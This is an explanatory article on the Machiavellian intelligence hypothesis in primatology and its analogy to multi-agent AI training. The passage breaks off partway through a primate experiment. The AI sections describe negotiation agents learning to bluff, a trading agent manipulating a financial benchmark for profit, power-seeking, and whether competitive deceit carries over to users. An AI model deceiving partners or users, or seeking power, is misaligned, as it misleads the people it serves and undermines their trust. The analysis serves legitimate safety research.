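# The Machiavellian Intelligence Hypothesis as an Analogy for Multi-Agent AI Training

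## The hypothesis, multi-agent training and the argument that links them

The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis is that the need to outwit, ally with and manage other group members was a main driver of the evolution of primate and human intelligence. Competing explanations emphasize physical challenges, such as the difficulty of finding food. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten named the hypothesis in 1988, developing an idea of the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey. Some AI researchers have since taken it to suggest a way to make artificial agents clever, since if rivalry within groups did this for primates, rivalry among agents might do the same for them. Others take it as a warning, because the same history may have made primates deceitful and eager for rank, and AI systems trained among rivals might turn out the same way.

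### A social problem that rewards cunning

Byrne (2018), in *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective*, gives the example of a young monkey that watches an adult monopolise a good source of food. The youngster cannot drive the adult off, so it screams. Its mother, who outranks the adult, rushes to help and displaces the supposed attacker, leaving the food to the youngster. Primatologists call this tactical deception, which means using a normally honest behaviour in a way that misleads another individual to the deceiver's advantage. The trick depends on kinship and rank rather than on strength.

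Tactical deception may not require much more than fast learning and a good knowledge of one's companions. Byrne points out that observers report it only in certain individuals, and that its form varies even within a species, which makes a genetic explanation improbable. A monkey that once screamed in real distress and happened to end up with the food could learn within a few tries to scream for food, if it already knew its companions well. It would not need to imagine what its mother believes.

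Much of the behaviour that the hypothesis covers is friendly. Monkeys groom unrelated companions who later side with them in fights, and they make up after quarrels. Byrne holds that the ultimate benefits are selfish, though the means may or may not be altruistic. Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, read the hypothesis more narrowly, as a claim about individuals who compete to steal food and mates, and they treat tactical deception as its defining feature. They distinguish it from the social brain hypothesis, the broader claim that the demands of group life, both cooperative and competitive, explain large primate brains. Other researchers use the two names interchangeably. The choice of reading affects what one expects of AI. On the narrow reading, social intelligence and deceit develop together, while on the broad one, cooperation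 could explain much of the intelligence.

Machiavellianism, by contrast, is a human personality trait. Byrne describes it as an ability to detach from conventional morality and emotion to better deceive and manipulate people. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark is a collection of text-based adventure games that researchers use to measure how often AI agents behave unethically or seek power while pursuing their goals.

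### How an agent learns from other agents

The AI models discussed here are large sets of adjustable numbers, and training is the process of adjusting them. Pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, teaches it to predict large amounts of mostly human-written text. The model guesses the next word of a passage, and training adjusts its numbers to make the word the writer used more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model tries actions, and training adjusts it to repeat those that earn reward, which is a score defined by the designers.

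Training is multi-agent when one agent's reward depends on what other agents do. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple example. Two agents see the same collection of books, hats and balls and must divide it by exchanging messages in English. Each has a private list of what the items are worth, and the whole collection is worth 10 points to each agent. If they fail to agree, both score zero.

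Suppose two agents, A and B, are dividing one book, two hats and three balls. To A, the book is worth 1 point, each hat 3 and each ball 1. To B, the book is worth 4, each ball 2 and the hats nothing. If A takes the hats and B takes everything else, A scores 6 and B scores 10. If A gets the balls as well, A scores 9 and B scores 4. Both agents prefer either deal to no deal, but A prefers the second and B prefers the first. This is a mixed-motive setting, meaning that the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Chess is not mixed-motive, because one player's gain is always the other's loss, and neither is a team whose members all want exactly the same result. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) hold that the vast majority of real strategic interactions are mixed-motive.

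Because the values are private, the agents can deceive each other. Agent B has no use for hats, but A does not know this, so B can first demand the hats and then pretend to give them up reluctantly in return for the balls.

Lewis and colleagues first trained a network to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, which amounts to pretraining in miniature. The network wrote fluent English but was too willing to compromise. They then had it negotiate against a fixed copy of itself and used reinforcement learning to raise its score. After each negotiation, every word the agent had produced received, in essence, the weight

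$$\gamma^{T-t}(r-\mu)$$

where $r$ is the agent's score, $\mu$ its average score so far, $T$ the length of the dialogue and $t$ the position of the word. The researchers set $\gamma$ to 0.95, so that words near the end counted for more. If the average is 5 and the agent scores 7, the last word has a weight of 2 and a word ten places earlier a weight of about 1.2, and the procedure makes both likelier in future. A score of 3 would make them less likely. Nothing in the formula refers to honesty. A fair offer and a bluff that lead to the same score, at the same point in the dialogue, have the same weight. The only counterweight was a round of imitation after every four rounds of reinforcement learning, which the researchers added to stop the agent's language from drifting away from English.

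In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) explain in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* that a beginner training against a grandmaster never wins, and so never receives a reward to learn from. A copy of the beginner is an opponent of the right strength, and remains so as both improve. This produces an autocurriculum, a sequence of ever harder challenges that arises because the other agents keep improving. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues liken it to the arms race between cheetahs and their prey, in which faster hunters favour faster prey and vice versa. In the social version of that race, individuals get better at predicting one another and at being hard to predict.

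### The argument in four steps

The warning drawn from primates rests on four premises:

1. Social competition drove the evolution of intelligence.
2. It also produced deceit and status-seeking.
3. Multi-agent training applies a similar pressure to AI systems.
4. The resulting dispositions carry over to other settings, including dealings with people.

If all four hold, AI systems trained among rivals should tend to manipulate people and to seek power, meaning resources, influence or control beyond what the assigned task requires. The AI researcher Richard Ngo called a version of this plausible in *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.

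Evidence for step 1, the claim about the origin of intelligence, has to come mostly from comparisons among living animals. If social life drove the evolution of intelligence, species with more demanding societies should have larger brains or learn better, once researchers have controlled for diet, body size and other factors. Individuals of one species might differ in the same way, and Byrne cites a study in which Australian magpies from larger groups learned better. But Dunbar and Shultz stress that nearly all the work on primate brains is correlational. Every rival explanation also has some data in its favour. Group size and brain size would also be linked if large brains had evolved for another reason and then made large groups possible. The useful studies therefore test several explanations against the same data.

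Step 2 claims that competition also produced deceit and status-seeking. Observations of monkeys doing these things are not enough to support it, because they fit two accounts. Competition may have bred a desire to deceive and outrank others, or it may have bred good memory and quick learning, after which some individuals learned that deceit benefits them. Byrne's view of tactical deception fits the second account better. Observing animals in situations where deceit or high rank gains them nothing would help distinguish the two. A commenter on Ngo's essay also pointed out that honesty evolved among competing humans too. Anyone who expects rivalry to produce deceit in machines has to explain why it would not produce honesty.

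Step 3, the claim that multi-agent training applies a similar pressure, can be tested by experiment. Nobody can rerun primate evolution, but a laboratory can train the same model twice, once with a reward for doing better than the other agents and once with a reward for its own result alone, and compare the two. Hammond and colleagues expect problems from rewards for relative performance, and also from tasks in which several agents must gain control of a limited resource. The comparison is essential because bad behaviour could also come from pretraining. A model trained on human text may have learned human vengefulness, or the common mistake of treating every negotiation as a fight over a fixed pie. If a model manipulates its partners after competitive training, that supports step 3 only if it manipulated them less before that training, or if a copy trained without rivals manipulates less.

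The analogy also depends on how closely the pressure in training resembles the social pressure on primates. Byrne argues that real social complexity arises only where group members know one another as individuals and treat each other accordingly. A winter flock of finches around a grain store does not qualify, however large. Two agents that divide some hats and balls once and never meet again seem closer to the flock than to a troop of monkeys. Training would be a better match if it kept the same agents together for long periods and let them remember past help and cheating.

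Step 4 concerns carry-over, which happens when behaviour learned in one training setting appears in others. Researchers could test for it by taking an agent that had learned to bluff in a game, giving it unrelated work for a human user, and checking whether it misleads the user. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues described questions of this sort as largely unanswered, including whether the effects of competitive training persist after further training and on tasks unlike the original ones. They also report that a trading agent learned to manipulate a financial benchmark because its training rewarded profit. This isn't evidence about carry-over, because the agent manipulated the same market in which it had learned to do so.

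The conclusion about AI can therefore fail even if the biology is right. Even if politics made apes clever and devious, multi-agent training may lack some feature of primate life, such as long acquaintance between individuals. Training might also teach deceit that agents use only in the game, or that later training removes. The conclusion also doesn't depend on the biology being right. If the search for fruit turned out to have enlarged primate brains, an agent rewarded for bluffing could still learn to bluff, and researchers would still have to test whether it also bluffed its users.

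### Capability and disposition

The argument can also fail between steps 3 and 4, if competition makes agents more skilled without making them behave worse. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried. A disposition is what a system tends to do when it has a choice, which the AI literature often calls a "propensity".

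The bargaining game shows how a capability can be separate from the disposition to exploit others with it. Suppose agent A is able to infer from B's messages that B has no use for hats. A can use this capability in more than one way. It can propose to take the hats and leave B the rest, which yields 16 points between them, the most that any division of these items allows. Or it can refuse to concede anything for the hats and hold out for the balls too, which yields 13 points in total but 9 for itself. An arms race in reading other agents would sharpen the inference in either case, but which use becomes a habit depends on the reward. An agent rewarded only for its own points will learn to hold out whenever B tends to give in, so the skill and the habit of exploiting it may well grow together. If the designers rewarded the joint total instead, each agent would still have reason to find out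 what the other values, and much less reason to hide its own values. Hammond and colleagues likewise treat dispositions and capabilities as distinct but not always independent, noting that an agent might become more deceptive only once it can deceive reliably.

How dangerous an AI system is depends on both its capabilities and its dispositions. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming by AI systems, accepts that a capability for harm is a risk even without any tendency to use it, but treats this as a different order of risk because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. Dispositions are also harder to establish. Researchers can test a capability by asking the model to do its best, but to test a disposition they need enough situations in which the model could behave either way to reveal a tendency. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research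 Priorities* (2025) describes the science of evaluating capabilities and dispositions in the most advanced systems as being at an early stage.

Models with similar capabilities can nonetheless differ greatly in disposition. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Vallinder and Hughes had groups of language models play a repeated game where cooperation benefits everyone but each player is tempted to hold back. Successful strategies passed to the next generation of players. The models started with similar capabilities, but groups of Anthropic's Claude cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time throughout, while groups of OpenAI's GPT-4 began at around 70 per cent and declined, and groups of Google's Gemini were often below 60 per cent. Because the three companies had trained their models differently, the experiment cannot show which part of the training made the difference,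 or whether rivalry between agents had anything to do with it.

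## How primatologists came to see intelligence as social, 1966–1990

By the 1970s, psychologists had found that monkeys and apes were cleverer than life in the wild seemed to require. Chimpanzees could recognise their own reflections, and monkeys could learn to pick the odd object out of a set by a rule that changed with the circumstances. Neither skill had an obvious use in a forest. Humphrey (1976), in *The social function of intellect*, called this a conundrum. The gorillas he had watched for two months in the Virunga mountains of central Africa had plentiful food and few predators, and did little except eat, sleep and play. Natural selection tends to remove abilities whose disadvantages outweigh their benefits, so the apes' intelligence must have had a use that he had missed.

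Researchers had usually explained intelligence as a response to technical problems. Byrne recalls that they pointed to problems such as remembering safe places and noticing signs of danger, and in humans to toolmaking. They regarded complex societies as a by-product of the intelligence these problems had produced.

### Lemurs and the order of events

In 1966, Alison Jolly proposed that social life came before general intelligence, which might have evolved in response to it. She had begun studying lemurs, which belong to an early branch of the primate family tree, at the Berenty reserve in Madagascar in 1963, according to a University of Turin tribute. Jolly found that lemurs were much worse than monkeys at handling objects, yet they lived in complex groups and had comparable social skills. If technical intelligence had come first and made complex society possible, lemurs should not have had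 such a society.

The lemurs are good evidence that a complex primate society does not require a monkey's technical skill. They are weaker evidence that social life produces intelligence, and they partly count against that claim, because they lived in complex societies without becoming as clever as monkeys. Either monkeys faced some further pressure, or lemur society is less demanding than it looks. Few researchers pursued the question. MacLean (2016) notes that studies relating lemurs' cognition to their way of life remained rare until recently.

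MacLean credits Jolly with first formulating the hypothesis, while other accounts start with Humphrey or with Frans de Waal's book *Chimpanzee Politics* (1982). The early texts resolve most of this disagreement. Humphrey added a postscript to his paper saying he had been told of Jolly's, which anticipated his argument at several points. In *Tactical deception in primates*, Whiten and Byrne (1988) trace the idea to both of them and to a 1953 paper by Michael Chance and Allan Mead. According to Byrne, the manoeuvring of male baboons had impressed Chance and Mead, who suggested that social challenges might select for greater intelligence. The basic idea therefore dates from 1953. Jolly turned it into a claim about whether social life or intelligence came first in primates, and Humphrey, ten years later, explained how the process could reinforce itself. De Waal's book came after these papers,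 and the hypothesis was named later still.

### Why other animals are a harder problem

Humphrey accepted that animals benefit from new ways of getting food, but doubted that they need much intelligence to acquire them. He defined low-level intelligence as expecting something to happen because it happened before in similar circumstances, and high-level or "creative" intelligence as working out what will follow from a combination of events that the animal has never met. Chimpanzees need only low-level intelligence to fish for termites by pushing probes into the mounds, although the technique looks creative. When the researcher Teleki tried it, he could find no way to work out in advance which probe to use, where to insert it or how to twist it, so he had to learn by trial and error and by copying an experienced chimpanzee. Humphrey suspected that chimpanzees with good techniques to copy might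 need less inventiveness than the baboons living beside them.

Copying, however, requires a community in which the young depend on others long enough to learn and older animals stay around to learn from. Its members have different relatives and different interests, and they will quarrel over food and mates when these are scarce. Each benefits from keeping the group intact, but also from outmanoeuvring the others. Humphrey argued that animals need creative intelligence to balance these two interests.

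The problem is hard because other animals react to what a monkey does, whereas a fruit tree does not. Suppose a monkey is planning two moves and has three options each time. If nothing reacts, it has 3 × 3 = 9 sequences to consider. If a rival can answer each move in three ways, there are 9 × 9 = 81. The monkey must also guess which answer is likely, using brief, ambiguous evidence that its own behaviour alters. Past experience helps less than it does with termites, because the rival may change tactics. Humphrey compared this planning to a chess player's. To illustrate the difference between physical and social problems, he used Robinson Crusoe, whose life on the island he thought became really difficult only when Man Friday arrived.

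Humphrey also pointed out that social rivals belong to the same breeding population. This sets them apart from prey, which also react to the animals hunting them. If cleverer animals do better in social contests and have more offspring as a result, and if cleverness is partly heritable, then cleverness will spread. The next generation will face cleverer rivals, and a degree of cunning that once gave an advantage will become ordinary. Humphrey called this an evolutionary ratchet, and the autocurriculum of self-play has the same structure.

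Humphrey expected the ratchet to stop eventually, because time spent on social life is time not spent finding food. An animal that socialises all morning must be at least twice as productive in the afternoon. He thought a complex society would be worthwhile only where better techniques made work much more productive, as he believed they did when human ancestors moved onto the savannah.

Humphrey argued from plausibility and had no measurements of social complexity or intelligence. He recognised that his argument predicted a correlation between the two across species, and he named two apparent exceptions. Wolves seemed to have complex societies without the intelligence to match, while orangutans seemed intelligent despite their simple social lives. He proposed a laboratory test in which an animal could reach its goal only by adapting to conditions that its own behaviour kept changing. The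 animal's partner in this test could be a "social robot" controlled by a computer.

### Coalitions at Arnhem Zoo

Frans de Waal's *Chimpanzee Politics* described in detail the social plotting in a chimpanzee colony at Arnhem Zoo in the Netherlands, where four adult males and nine adult females lived with their young on an island of nearly a hectare. On an Emory University page, de Waal recalls that he had been trained to avoid talking about animals' intentions, and that he was risking his career by ascribing Machiavellian tactics to them.

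De Waal (1986), in *The Brutal Elimination of a Rival Among Captive Male Chimpanzees*, summarises the struggles described in the book and continues the story to 1981. He determined rank from the pant-grunt, a submissive greeting that only one chimpanzee in any pair gives to the other. At first the oldest male, Yeroen, held the top or "alpha" position. In the summer of 1976 another male, Luit, stopped greeting him and began to challenge him with noisy displays. All the adult females took Yeroen's side. A younger male, Nikkie, helped Luit against the females but never joined him in attacking Yeroen directly. After several months Yeroen submitted.

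Luit went on to win the loyalty of almost all the females, but his strength made him a poor ally for the other two males, Yeroen and Nikkie, because the strongest partner in an alliance will try to keep the benefits for himself. Yeroen and Nikkie could gain more by joining forces and sharing. About a year after Luit's victory, Yeroen sided with Nikkie, and together they made Nikkie the alpha male.

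High rank did not always bring more matings. Yeroen had monopolised matings until 1976, and in 1978, when Nikkie was alpha, Yeroen still mated nearly twice as often as Nikkie or Luit. He enlisted Luit to help keep Nikkie away from fertile females, and Nikkie to help keep Luit away. Towards the end of 1978, Nikkie and Luit stopped helping him against each other, and both then mated more often than he did.

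The coalition between Yeroen and Nikkie broke up in July 1980. Yeroen held out a hand to Nikkie for help keeping Luit from a female, but Nikkie walked away, and Yeroen jumped on him and bit him. Two days later the keepers found Yeroen and Nikkie badly injured after a night in the sleeping quarters. Luit became alpha again, apparently without defeating anyone. Over the next ten weeks, the observers recorded 19 matings, one of them by Luit. One night in September he suffered injuries that killed him. Nobody saw the fight, but because Nikkie was unhurt and Yeroen had only superficial wounds, de Waal inferred that they had attacked Luit together. Nikkie became alpha again and had nearly all the matings.

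At the same formal rank, one male got almost all the matings and another almost none, depending largely on who would support him. These figures, from 234 observed matings, are some evidence for Humphrey's assumption that social skill helps animals reproduce. But they come from four captive males, and matings are only a rough guide to offspring. A few years in one colony also cannot show whether political skill enlarged the brains of chimpanzees' ancestors.

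### Collecting cases of deception

In their 1988 book *Machiavellian Intelligence*, Byrne and Whiten reprinted the papers by Chance and Mead, Jolly, and Humphrey along with newer work. They were studying deception at the time. Primatologists discussed cases of it among themselves but seldom published them. An observer might see only a few in years of fieldwork, and a few cases looked like anecdotes.

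Whiten and Byrne tried to overcome this by pooling reports of tactical deception, which they requested from 115 primatologists in a questionnaire. Their definition at first required that the deceptive use be rare, that the act have a more common honest version and that the victim be a familiar individual, but they dropped these requirements after criticism. Bluffing, for example, could be common where an animal that ignored a genuine warning might die. They kept all 75 records submitted as possible cases, including doubtful ones, and also drew on published reports.

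They sorted the records into five classes and thirteen subclasses by what the deceiver achieved: concealing something, distracting another animal, giving a false impression of itself, using a third animal as a tool against its target, or deflecting the target onto a scapegoat.

Hans Kummer saw one case of concealment while watching hamadryas baboons from a cliff. An adult female took 20 minutes to shift about two metres, while seated, to a place behind a rock some 50 centimetres high, where she began to groom a young male. The unit's adult male leader often did not tolerate such grooming. From where he was resting, he could see her tail, her back and the top of her head, but not her arms or the young male, who was bending down. Her slow movement was Kummer's only reason to doubt that this was an accident.

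Whiten and Byrne had seen a case of distraction themselves. A nearly grown male baboon attacked a youngster, whose screams brought several adults running over the hill. The attacker saw them coming, stood on his hind legs and stared across the valley, as baboons do when they have noticed a predator or another troop. The adults stopped and looked in the same direction, and never attacked him. The observers searched the valley with binoculars and found no predator or other troop.

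The most elaborate record involved two chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania, where researchers fed the animals from metal boxes that opened remotely. One chimpanzee was alone when his box opened. Just then another appeared at the edge of the clearing, and the first quickly closed the box, walked off a few metres and sat down as if nothing had happened. The second left, hid behind a tree and watched. When the first reopened the box, the second came out and took the bananas. One critic asked why the second chimpanzee, evidently the dominant one, had not just driven the first away. The observer, Plooij, explained that the researchers kept the boxes shut whenever two animals were present, so the second would have gained nothing by doing so.

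### Learned tricks or an understanding of minds

Cases like these suggest that an animal can think about what another sees or believes. In commentaries published with the article, several researchers objected that simpler explanations were enough. The sociologist John Baldwin pointed out that an animal could learn to deceive from a lucky accident, as the screaming monkey might have done, and that further rewards could make the act more subtle. Punishment could also teach an animal to keep quiet or hide its food. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett was not convinced even by Kummer's baboon. She may have understood that a rock blocks a line of sight without thinking about the leader's mind, much as a hunting animal keeps downwind of its prey.

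Whiten and Byrne replied that they had assumed ordinary learning explained most cases, and had credited the animals with understanding other minds in very few. They agreed that no single observation could establish such understanding, but they defended their method, arguing that coincidence becomes less likely when independent observers report the same tactic in different animals. Observers can also strengthen their reports by recording how often the act occurs when there is nothing to gain. If a female baboon grooms a certain male's chin in only one minute out of a thousand, she is unlikely to have been doing it by chance just when he needed to be distracted from a piece of meat.

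When an animal repeats a tactic, the tactic is less likely to be an accident, but the animal has also had more chances to learn it by reward. Laboratory experiments that rely on long training have the same problem. Whiten and Byrne therefore favoured following one animal from infancy to catch its first use of each tactic, and they added questions to their next questionnaire about how the animal might have learned it.

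Their reply makes a good case that primates deceive one another, but it does not settle how much they understand when they do. It also does not establish the second step of the argument about AI, that social competition produced deceit. The first questionnaire included a question about where each tactic came from, but even the most diligent respondents could say almost nothing about this. The records therefore cannot show whether the deception came from an evolved inclination or a learned habit.

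Comparisons between species were uncertain too. Chimpanzees provided examples in nine of the thirteen subclasses and gorillas in two. Chimpanzees may be cleverer, but the difference could also arise because gorillas live in small, stable families that offer few chances to deceive, and because all the chimpanzee examples came from captive animals or animals that people fed and watched closely. *Cognitive Evolution in Primates* (1992) draws on a larger catalogue and adjusts for how much researchers had studied each group. It reports the most deception in baboons and especially chimpanzees, and links such differences partly to the size of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. The catalogue contained no cases from lemurs and their close relatives, the animals whose social life had given Jolly the idea.

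### The place of cooperation

The founders gave cooperation a larger role than the word "Machiavellian" suggests. Humphrey proposed that the chief role of creative intellect was "to hold society together". He also criticized his own comparison of social life to chess, because a good chess player plays only to win, whereas social animals temper their selfishness with sympathy. By sympathy he meant a tendency to make a partner's goals partly one's own, which he thought was probably an evolved adaptation. At Arnhem, de Waal found that males groomed each other much more than usual during struggles for status. When commentators complained that deception was too narrow a subject, Whiten and Byrne agreed that it was only one aspect of social manipulation, which they said also included cooperation.

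Researchers had reported no cases of deception among gibbons, marmosets or tamarins, which typically live in monogamous families and cooperate closely. Whiten and Byrne thought that such animals would seldom benefit from deceit even if they were capable of it. The evidence is thin, since Whiten and Byrne had sent the questionnaire to only twelve people who studied these groups. But an animal caught deceiving may lose its companions' help, which is a greater loss for animals that depend on it more.

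## Testing the hypothesis on primate brains and behaviour, 1992 to the present

The founders of the hypothesis argued from field observations and plausibility. Dunbar (1998), in *The Social Brain Hypothesis*, recalls that the few measurements available in the late 1980s tended to favour ecological explanations of brain size, while the evidence for a social explanation was at best anecdotal. Researchers have since tried to decide between the two kinds of explanation by comparing species and, later, by giving animals problems to solve.

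### Species as data points

A comparative test treats each species as one data point, pairing its brain size with its way of life. Robin Dunbar, an evolutionary psychologist, tested competing explanations for brain size by giving each its own measurement. If the hard part of primate life is remembering where to find ripe fruit, species that eat the most fruit should have the largest brains. If it is navigation, brain size should increase with home range, the area over which the animals roam. If it is extracting hidden food such as termites, species that live on such food should have the largest brains. If it is dealing with companions, brain size should increase with group size.

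Dunbar admitted that group size is a crude measure of social complexity. Byrne's finches, for example, gather in large flocks without knowing one another. But field workers had counted groups in many species, while better measures existed for only one or two.

Brain size is an imperfect stand-in for intelligence because large animals have large brains partly to run their large bodies. Dunbar therefore used the neocortex ratio, the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. The neocortex makes up 50 to 80 per cent of a primate's brain and has grown far more during evolution than the older parts.

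Shared ancestry is another difficulty. If five macaque species inherited large brains and large groups from one ancestor, counting them as five cases counts a single evolutionary event five times. The method of independent contrasts avoids this by comparing differences between related lineages. Where two lineages split, researchers check whether the one with the larger neocortex also has the larger groups. Newer methods include the whole family tree in the statistical model, so that close relatives count for less as separate evidence.

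### Neocortex, group size and deception

In 1992, Dunbar, in *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates*, reported that group size went with relative neocortex size, while the ecological measures did not. Dunbar (1993), in *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans*, restated the result with its numbers. Across 36 genera, or sets of closely related species, the neocortex ratio accounted for 76 per cent of the variance in mean group size. The best-fitting line was

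$$\log_{10} N = 0.093 + 3.389\,\log_{10} C$$

where $N$ is the mean group size and $C$ the neocortex ratio. A ratio of 2 predicts groups of about 13, and a ratio of 2.5 groups of about 28. The human ratio of 4.1 gives 148, the source of the well-known claim that people can maintain about 150 relationships. That figure is an extrapolation, because the human ratio is about 50 per cent higher than any other primate's, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 100 to 231.

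Dunbar interpreted the relationship between neocortex size and group size in two ways. Over evolutionary time, the habitat determines how large a group the animals need, and selection enlarges the neocortex to match. For an animal alive today, the size of its neocortex limits how many relationships it can keep track of. Only the first interpretation makes social life the cause of larger brains. Dunbar believed it because an adult human brain makes up about 2 per cent of body weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, and he thought a large brain was unlikely to evolve without a strong benefit.

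The relationship was weaker in a stricter test. In 1998, Dunbar applied independent contrasts, a method that corrects for shared ancestry, to 24 species of monkeys, apes and humans. The neocortex ratio accounted for 39.5 per cent of the variance in group size. This is still a substantial effect, and the correction may not explain the whole drop, because the two samples differ. Dunbar had tried nine measures of brain size and kept the one that fitted best, which tends to inflate a result, although he reports that other measures gave similar answers.

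Group size is only indirect evidence about politics. Dunbar also cites work he did with Pawlowski and Lowen that is closer to the events at Arnhem. It compared only 11 species, and found that a male's rank affected his mating success less in species with larger neocortices. One would expect this if clever low-ranking males used coalitions and female preferences to get around stronger rivals, as Yeroen did.

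Byrne and Nadia Corp looked at deception itself in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (2004). They used field records of tactical deception from 18 species, which came from all the major branches of the primate family tree (Zimmer, *Machiavellian Monkeys*, 2004). After adjusting for how much observers had studied each species, they found that neocortex volume predicted how often members of a species deceived one another. Neither group size nor the size of the rest of the brain had a significant effect.

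Group size did not predict the rate of deception, as it should have if primates in large groups deceived more only because they had more companions to deceive. Byrne and Corp suggest instead that the size of the neocortex limits the rapid social learning behind deception, so their result is mainly evidence about a capability. Byrne expected that a measure of cooperative skill would have given a similar result, had one existed. The finding does not show what enlarged the neocortex, since a brain that grew because it helped with finding fruit might be just as good at deceiving.

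### Fruit or companions

Group size was not always a better predictor than the ecological measures. Deaner and colleagues (2000), in *Comparative tests of primate cognition*, compared three ways of adjusting brain measurements for size. With two of the methods, either group size or home range could be the better predictor, depending on whether they left out extreme species, corrected for ancestry or adjusted home range for body mass. They found no good reason to prefer any of the three methods and concluded that the existing comparative studies were inconclusive.

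DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) challenged the hypothesis most directly in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*. They used a much larger sample than earlier studies, newer family trees and several measures of social life. After controlling for body size and ancestry, they found that fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters and that none of the social measures predicted brain size. DeCasien recalls in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* finding the social brain hypothesis convincing as an undergraduate, when it was the prevailing idea.

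Powell, Isler and Barton (2017), in *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*, asked whether any such result would hold with different data. They took two collections of field data, each covering roughly a hundred species, and ran the same analysis on both, with group size, home range, diet, daytime activity and living on the ground as possible predictors of brain size. Home range predicted brain size in both collections, daytime activity in one, and group size in neither. They then cut both collections to the same species and used identical brain measurements. Diet was now the significant predictor in one and home range in the other. Only the field data still differed, so disagreements about how the same species live were enough to change the result.

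The small size of the effects helps to explain this. Body size alone accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in brain size in one collection and 73 per cent in the other. Adding all five features of the animals' lives raised these figures to 80 and 75 per cent. The social and ecological explanations therefore concern only a few percentage points of the variation, and errors in the field data could easily determine which one fits better.

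Group size did better in one analysis, in which Powell and colleagues kept only the species in the 1981 collection of brain measurements that Dunbar had relied on. The best model for both datasets then contained group size and leaf-eating. Dunbar's finding thus holds up in his own sample, but it may depend partly on which brains anatomists had measured by 1981. Powell and colleagues doubt that correlations with brain size can reveal what selected for intelligence, a doubt that applies to fruit-eating as much as to group size.

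Dunbar and Susanne Shultz accept that diet matters, but they think a richer diet provides the energy for a large brain, not the reason to have one. They add that most primate species show no inventive foraging, although their brains vary greatly in size, so inventiveness can hardly explain the variation. Shultz and Dunbar (2022) pooled 44 published analyses in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* and found that social behaviour was associated with neocortex size and absolute brain volume, while diet was associated with brain size relative to the body. If so, the two camps were partly measuring different things, since DeCasien, Powell and their colleagues had all adjusted whole-brain size for body size.

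Other work is harder to classify. *Why big brains?* (2021) reports that diet appeared in every best-fitting model of primate brains, including the models of particular regions, but also reports a link between whole-brain volume and two measures of social life. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging challenges in primates* (2024) argues that whole-brain size is too crude a measure, and that researchers should match specific regions to specific mental operations. In an earlier study by the same team, which used 29 brain scans from five species, daily travel distance had about ten times the weight of group size.

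Dunbar still defends the neocortex measure. In a recent manuscript, *What Relative Neocortex Size Tells Us About Social Evolution*, he finds that neocortex volume accounts for 49 per cent of the variance in group size and the rest of the brain for 40 per cent. He does not correct for ancestry, partly because some 30 earlier tests of this relationship gave the same outcome with or without the correction. He also sorts primates into four grades, with average groups of about 3, 9, 17 and 35 animals, and links the move to the larger groups with a larger neocortex. The grades are less impressive than they look, because he formed them from each species' distance from a line relating group size to the neocortex, which builds in some difference in group size between them.

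The fruit explanation has its own problem, because nobody has shown how a larger brain helps a fruit-eater. Discover's *Bigger Brains Don't Make for Better Foragers* describes a study by Hirsch and colleagues, who followed several kinds of mammal that feed on the fruit of *Dipteryx* trees. They measured the efficiency of each animal's route by dividing the time it spent feeding in these trees by the distance it travelled to reach them. Capuchins and spider monkeys, which have large brains, took no more efficient routes than mammals with smaller brains. The result counts against the idea that remembering fruit trees enlarged the brain, at least for this one kind of tree, but it does not affect the claim that fruit supplies the energy for a larger brain.

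The latest version of Dunbar's account, *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (July 2026), combines the two explanations. It reports that primate brains grew in lineages that relied on large groups, rather than large bodies, as their main defence against predators, and that substantial growth was possible only for species that ate more fruit. This is a reasonable way to reconcile the conflicting correlations, but it is still an interpretation of correlations. In this account, primates live in groups because of predators, and the difficulties of social life follow from living in groups.

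### Testing the animals themselves

Behavioural experiments don't need to use brain size as a measure of intelligence. In *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013) tested 96 lemurs from six species. Lemurs are suitable because their brain size does not increase with their group size, so researchers can separate the effects of brain size and group size.

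In the social task, lemurs had a chance to steal food. Ten animals from each species first learned that a person sitting behind a piece of food would snatch it away if the animal came near. Each lemur then chose between two pieces of food with a person behind each. Only one of the two people could see the food. In some trials the person who couldn't see it had their back turned, and in others the food lay behind that person's head. In the hardest trials, one person wore a headband over the eyes and the other wore it over the mouth.

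The lemurs chose the safe food 67.5 per cent of the time when one person's back was turned and 62 per cent of the time when the food lay behind someone's head. They did no better than chance with the headbands. Ring-tailed lemurs, which typically live in groups of about 16, averaged 75 per cent over the whole task, compared with 55 per cent for mongoose lemurs, which live in groups of about three. The average score rose by about 1.7 percentage points for each additional member of a species' typical group. Group size did not predict performance on a separate test of self-control, and brain size did not predict performance on either task.

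This result supports the hypothesis because it links group size to a specifically social skill, one that would help a subordinate animal steal from a rival. But it is based on only six species. Without the ring-tailed lemurs, the link remained significant only when the person's back was turned. The ruffed lemurs also did worse than the mongoose lemurs despite living in larger groups.

A second experiment pointed the other way. Devaine, San-Galli and colleagues (2017), in *Reading wild minds*, had 39 animals from seven species, ranging from lemurs to gorillas and chimpanzees, play a guessing game against familiar zookeepers. The keeper hid food in one hand, and the animal picked a hand. An algorithm chose the hand for the keeper, and each animal met three versions of it over sessions of 60 rounds:

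- The simplest followed a preset sequence that favoured one hand 65 per cent of the time.
- Another tracked which hand the animal had been choosing and hid the food in the other.
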